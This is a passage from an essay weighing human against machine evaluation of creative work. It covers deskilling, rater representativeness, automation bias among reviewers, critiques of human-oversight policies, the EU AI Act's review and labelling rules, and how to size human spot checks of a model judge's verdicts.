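People also have a reason to judge that doesn't depend on the verdict. Nguyen thinks searching for the right interpretation is more valuable than having it. If so, people who leave the search to a machine lose something even when the machine is right. A second premise is that people who stop judging get worse at it and may not be able to resume.

Some evidence of such a decline comes from medicine. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 that doctors at four Polish centres found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of those they performed without AI afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes may explain some of the fall, and spotting a growth is a different skill from judging a novel. But the study does show that the second premise is worth testing for editors and curators.

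One objection is that people can still judge pictures for pleasure even if a company uses machines to evaluate its stock photographs. People still play chess, although computers have been better at it for decades. Much paid evaluation is also not worth doing for its own sake. Someone who rates 300 similar pictures of harbours, for example, probably won't miss the work if a machine takes it over.

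The objection is right about harbours but less convincing about professional judgement, which people often learn through routine work. A junior reader at a magazine may read hundreds of weak submissions before she can explain what is wrong with a nearly good one. If a machine does the first screening, the magazine saves her wages now but may have trouble finding an editor in ten years. This is a reason to keep people in the jobs where they learn to judge, even if a machine could do them adequately.

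Machines can support the activity too. Arielli suggests that people may feel freer to experiment in front of a machine, because they don't fear its disapproval. A student might show a model a first draft that she would be embarrassed to show her teacher, and revise it before asking for a human opinion.

### Cost and scale

The simplest argument against human evaluators is that there is too much to evaluate. By August 2023, according to Arielli, people had used text-to-image programs to make more than 15 billion pictures, about as many as photographers took between 1826 and 1975. Musicians and companies were uploading more than 120,000 tracks a day to streaming services. At three minutes each, that is 6,000 hours of music, so it would take 750 people working eight-hour days just to hear every track once.

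A streaming service has to decide which tracks reach an audience, but people don't have to hear them all. It could use a machine to choose a few hundred and have people judge those. This is cheap and often sensible, but people never hear what the machine discards. If the machine consistently discards good songs in an unfamiliar style, the people judging the rest will have no sign that anything is wrong.

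Human evaluation of cultural meaning is especially expensive. Qadri and colleagues accept that their workshops do not scale well, but reply that this also shows the limits of scale, since meanings differ from place to place and one method applied everywhere may miss those differences. That is a fair reply, but a company with a limited budget still has to decide which communities to consult first.

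### Whom the raters represent

Paid human evaluators may not represent the public. *Position* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly 89% of the people whose choices trained the image reward model HPSv3 were aged 18 to 40. About half of the world's adults are over 40.

The developers narrowed the range of taste when they selected raters, before they filtered the ratings for agreement. To take part, people had to reach 80% agreement with professional artists. This rule excludes careful people with unusual taste as well as careless people, and the resulting data cannot show how many of each were excluded. A developer who advertised the score as "human preference" would be describing the preferences of a selected group as if they were those of people in general.

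Even a well-chosen panel may not be independent of the machines it judges. Guo and colleagues use "reversed alignment" to describe users adapting to the taste built into a generator. If people see polished pictures every day and come to expect them, their new ratings will partly reflect the old reward model. This weakens the argument from change, because new human ratings may capture less new taste than they seem to.

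These problems count against badly chosen raters more than against human judgement in general. Replacing the raters with a model trained on their ratings would keep the bias and make it harder to see.

### Reviewers who defer to the machine

Many companies would like to combine a machine's speed with a person's judgement by having the person review the machine's evaluations. This works only if the reviewer is willing to disagree. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal treatment of automation bias, the human tendency to rely too heavily on an AI system's output.

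Some of the clearest evidence again comes from medicine. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists classified mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced group chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced group was less affected, but its accuracy still fell from 82% to 46% when the suggestion was wrong.

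People may treat advice about art differently from advice about a mammogram, which has a correct classification. Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported in 2019 that people forecasting songs' chart positions gave more weight to advice they thought came from an algorithm than to advice they thought came from other people. But chart positions reflect sales and listening rather than a judgment of the song's quality. Noah Castelo, Maarten Bos and Donald Lehmann found in the same year that people rely less on algorithms for tasks that seem subjective. An editor might therefore resist a machine's assessment of a story but accept its sales forecast.

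None of these experiments observed editors at work. The research on AI labels is closer to editorial review, and shows that people rate poems lower when they believe a machine wrote them. But someone who distrusts a machine's poem may still trust its score for another person's poem, especially if the score looks precise and they have hundreds of poems left to read.

An inattentive human reviewer may be worse than none. Suppose a model approves 1,000 pictures, of which 100 have serious faults, and a careful reviewer would catch 80 of those. If she looks carefully at only one picture in five and approves the rest because the model did, she will catch about 16. The roughly 84 other faulty pictures will be published with a person's approval, and the public may trust them more for that reason.

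Two precautions would help. The reviewer could record her own verdict before seeing the machine's, so that she can't copy it. Her employer could also mix in some pictures with known faults and count how many she catches. Both take time, so a company that adopts them will save less by using the machine.

### Green's criticism of oversight policies

Governments often rely on human reviewers without taking such precautions. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), the policy scholar Ben Green surveyed 40 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He concluded that the policies rest on an unexamined assumption that people can perform the oversight functions assigned to them, and that the evidence suggests they cannot.

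Green also argues that such policies help agencies, and the companies that sell them algorithms, to avoid accountability for harm. If an algorithm wrongly refuses someone a benefit and an official has signed the refusal, the agency can blame the official, even if she had only two minutes to consider the case and no information apart from the algorithm's score.

Human reviewers at private companies also face time pressure. In an interview quoted in the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), Green said that people who review decisions to ban Gmail accounts have many cases and a tight schedule, and may not be good at evaluating these decisions in the first place.

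Green proposes that an agency should first have to justify using an algorithm at all, and show with evidence that any human oversight it plans will work. Under his proposal, the public could then review and approve these justifications democratically before the agency adopts the system. He does not conclude that algorithms should run without supervision.

The first part of this proposal would suit a publisher or an image company as well as a government. Before promising that "a human reviews every picture", an image company could plant some faulty pictures and publish the share its reviewers caught. Public approval makes more sense for a state arts council that wants a model to sort grant applications than for a private magazine, whose readers can cancel their subscriptions.

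### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act includes two provisions on human review that cover very little art and literature, though people could easily assume they cover more.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems (European Commission, *Article 14*). This oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights (text reproduced in DATUREX, *Art. 14 AI Act*). A program that ranks holiday photographs by beauty would not normally be high-risk. A program that grades school pupils' stories probably would be, because the Act lists the evaluation of learning outcomes as a high-risk use. The reason would be the program's effect on the pupils' education, not the literary nature of the work.

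Article 14 does not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as education and employment, and to 2 August 2028 for systems connected with products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. Systems on the market before those dates will generally be exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

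The article also requires developers to enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* argues that, by focusing on the providers of AI systems, the law does not adequately address design and context as causes of this bias. This seems right, since a reviewer with 400 cases to finish by five o'clock may know about automation bias and still accept most of the system's judgments.

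Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(4) has required organisations that use AI professionally to disclose deepfakes, which are AI-generated or altered images, sound or video that could pass as authentic. They must also label AI-generated or altered text that they publish to inform the public about matters of public interest. The text needs no label if it has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

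Under guidelines from the European Commission (2026), a review counts only if the reviewer has relevant knowledge, deliberately examines the substance of the text, and checks at least the facts. A spelling correction, a quick approval, or a review by another AI system is not enough. If someone uses AI to change the substance after the editor has signed off, the exception no longer applies.

The guidelines count cultural developments that may be a subject of public debate as matters of public interest, so a magazine that publishes an AI-written article about a public dispute over a museum's exhibition would probably have to label the article or have it properly reviewed. The guidelines exclude AI-generated fantasy novels from the rule, and most short stories entered for prizes presumably fall outside it too.

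Human review does not remove the duty to disclose a deepfake, but the disclosure can take a form that does not spoil the work if the deepfake is part of an evidently artistic, satirical or fictional work. The guidelines give the example of a film with an actor digitally made to look younger. Breaking these rules can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two amounts.

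Neither article requires a person to judge whether a work is beautiful, original or well written. A dull AI-written piece can be published without the label if an editor has checked every fact and someone holds editorial responsibility. People who want human judges of artistic quality will need other arguments, or will have to persuade publishers and prize organisers to adopt rules of their own.

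### How many verdicts people need to check

For many tasks, people can check a small sample of a machine's verdicts and leave the rest. Suppose a model judge has approved or rejected a million pictures. Human reviewers judge 200 of them, chosen at random, and agree with the machine on 180, or 90%. The usual 95% margin of error for a proportion p in a sample of n is

1.96 × √(p(1 - p)/n) = 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1/200) ≈ 0.042

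so the true rate of agreement is probably within about 4 points of 90%, or between 86% and 94%. The margin would be almost the same for ten thousand pictures or ten million. Halving it would take four times as many checks, or 800.

If reviewers earn £15 an hour and spend a minute on each picture, checking all one million would cost £250,000, while checking 200 would cost £50.

The reviewers must not see the machine's verdicts before making their own. Suppose they would disagree with the machine on 20% of the pictures if they judged independently, but seeing its verdicts first makes them defer to it in half of those cases. Measured agreement would then be 90% instead of 80%. A larger sample would make the estimate more precise but would not remove this bias.

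The sample must also include pictures that the machine rejected, or nobody will find out which ones it rejected wrongly. High agreement can mean little when nearly all the pictures are bad, as the Kerala boat results showed, so the reviewers should also report kappa or separate figures for approvals and rejections.

A random sample of 200 pictures is too small to check how well a machine judges pictures from minority cultures. If 4% of the pictures show Acehnese weddings, the sample will include about eight of them. Even if reviewers agreed with the machine on all eight, the true rate of agreement on such pictures could be as low as 69%, because at that rate they would still agree on all eight about 5% of the time. A developer who cares about these pictures has to sample them separately and have people who know Acehnese weddings review them.

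### Matching evaluators to judgements

The five arguments suggest different evaluators for different judgements, and one piece of work may need several. For the cover of a cookbook from Kerala, software could check the resolution, a sample of likely buyers could check a model's forecast of its appeal, and people from Kerala could judge whether the clothes and dishes belong together. The table shows one reasonable way to divide the work. The entries for machines apply only if somebody has tested the machines on the task, and some of the entries for experts may change as machines improve.

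| Judgement | Evaluator | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a picture is sharp or a text is correctly spelled | Machine alone | The standard is clear and mistakes are easy to correct |
| Which photographs one user will like | Machine alone | The user sees the results and can overrule them |
| How a general audience will rate ordinary photographs | Machine with human spot checks | A sample of the audience can set the standard, but taste changes |
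| Whether a picture shows the object or building requested | Machine with human spot checks | Machines catch many plain errors but miss some details of shape and material |
| Whether a generator repeats itself | Machine with human spot checks | Software can compare thousands of outputs, and people can check whether the ideas or only the words are alike |
| Whether a story deserves publication or a prize | Expert panel | Model judges agree only modestly with readers, and editors learn by judging |
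| Whether work in an unfamiliar style succeeds | Several expert panels with different tastes | Old ratings are a poor guide, and one panel may miss what another sees |
| Whether a picture demeans or misrepresents a community | Community panel | Members know what the details mean and have a claim to be heard |
| What a generator should show by default when someone asks for a picture of a community | Community panel | The choice affects how others see its members, whatever a machine predicts they would say |
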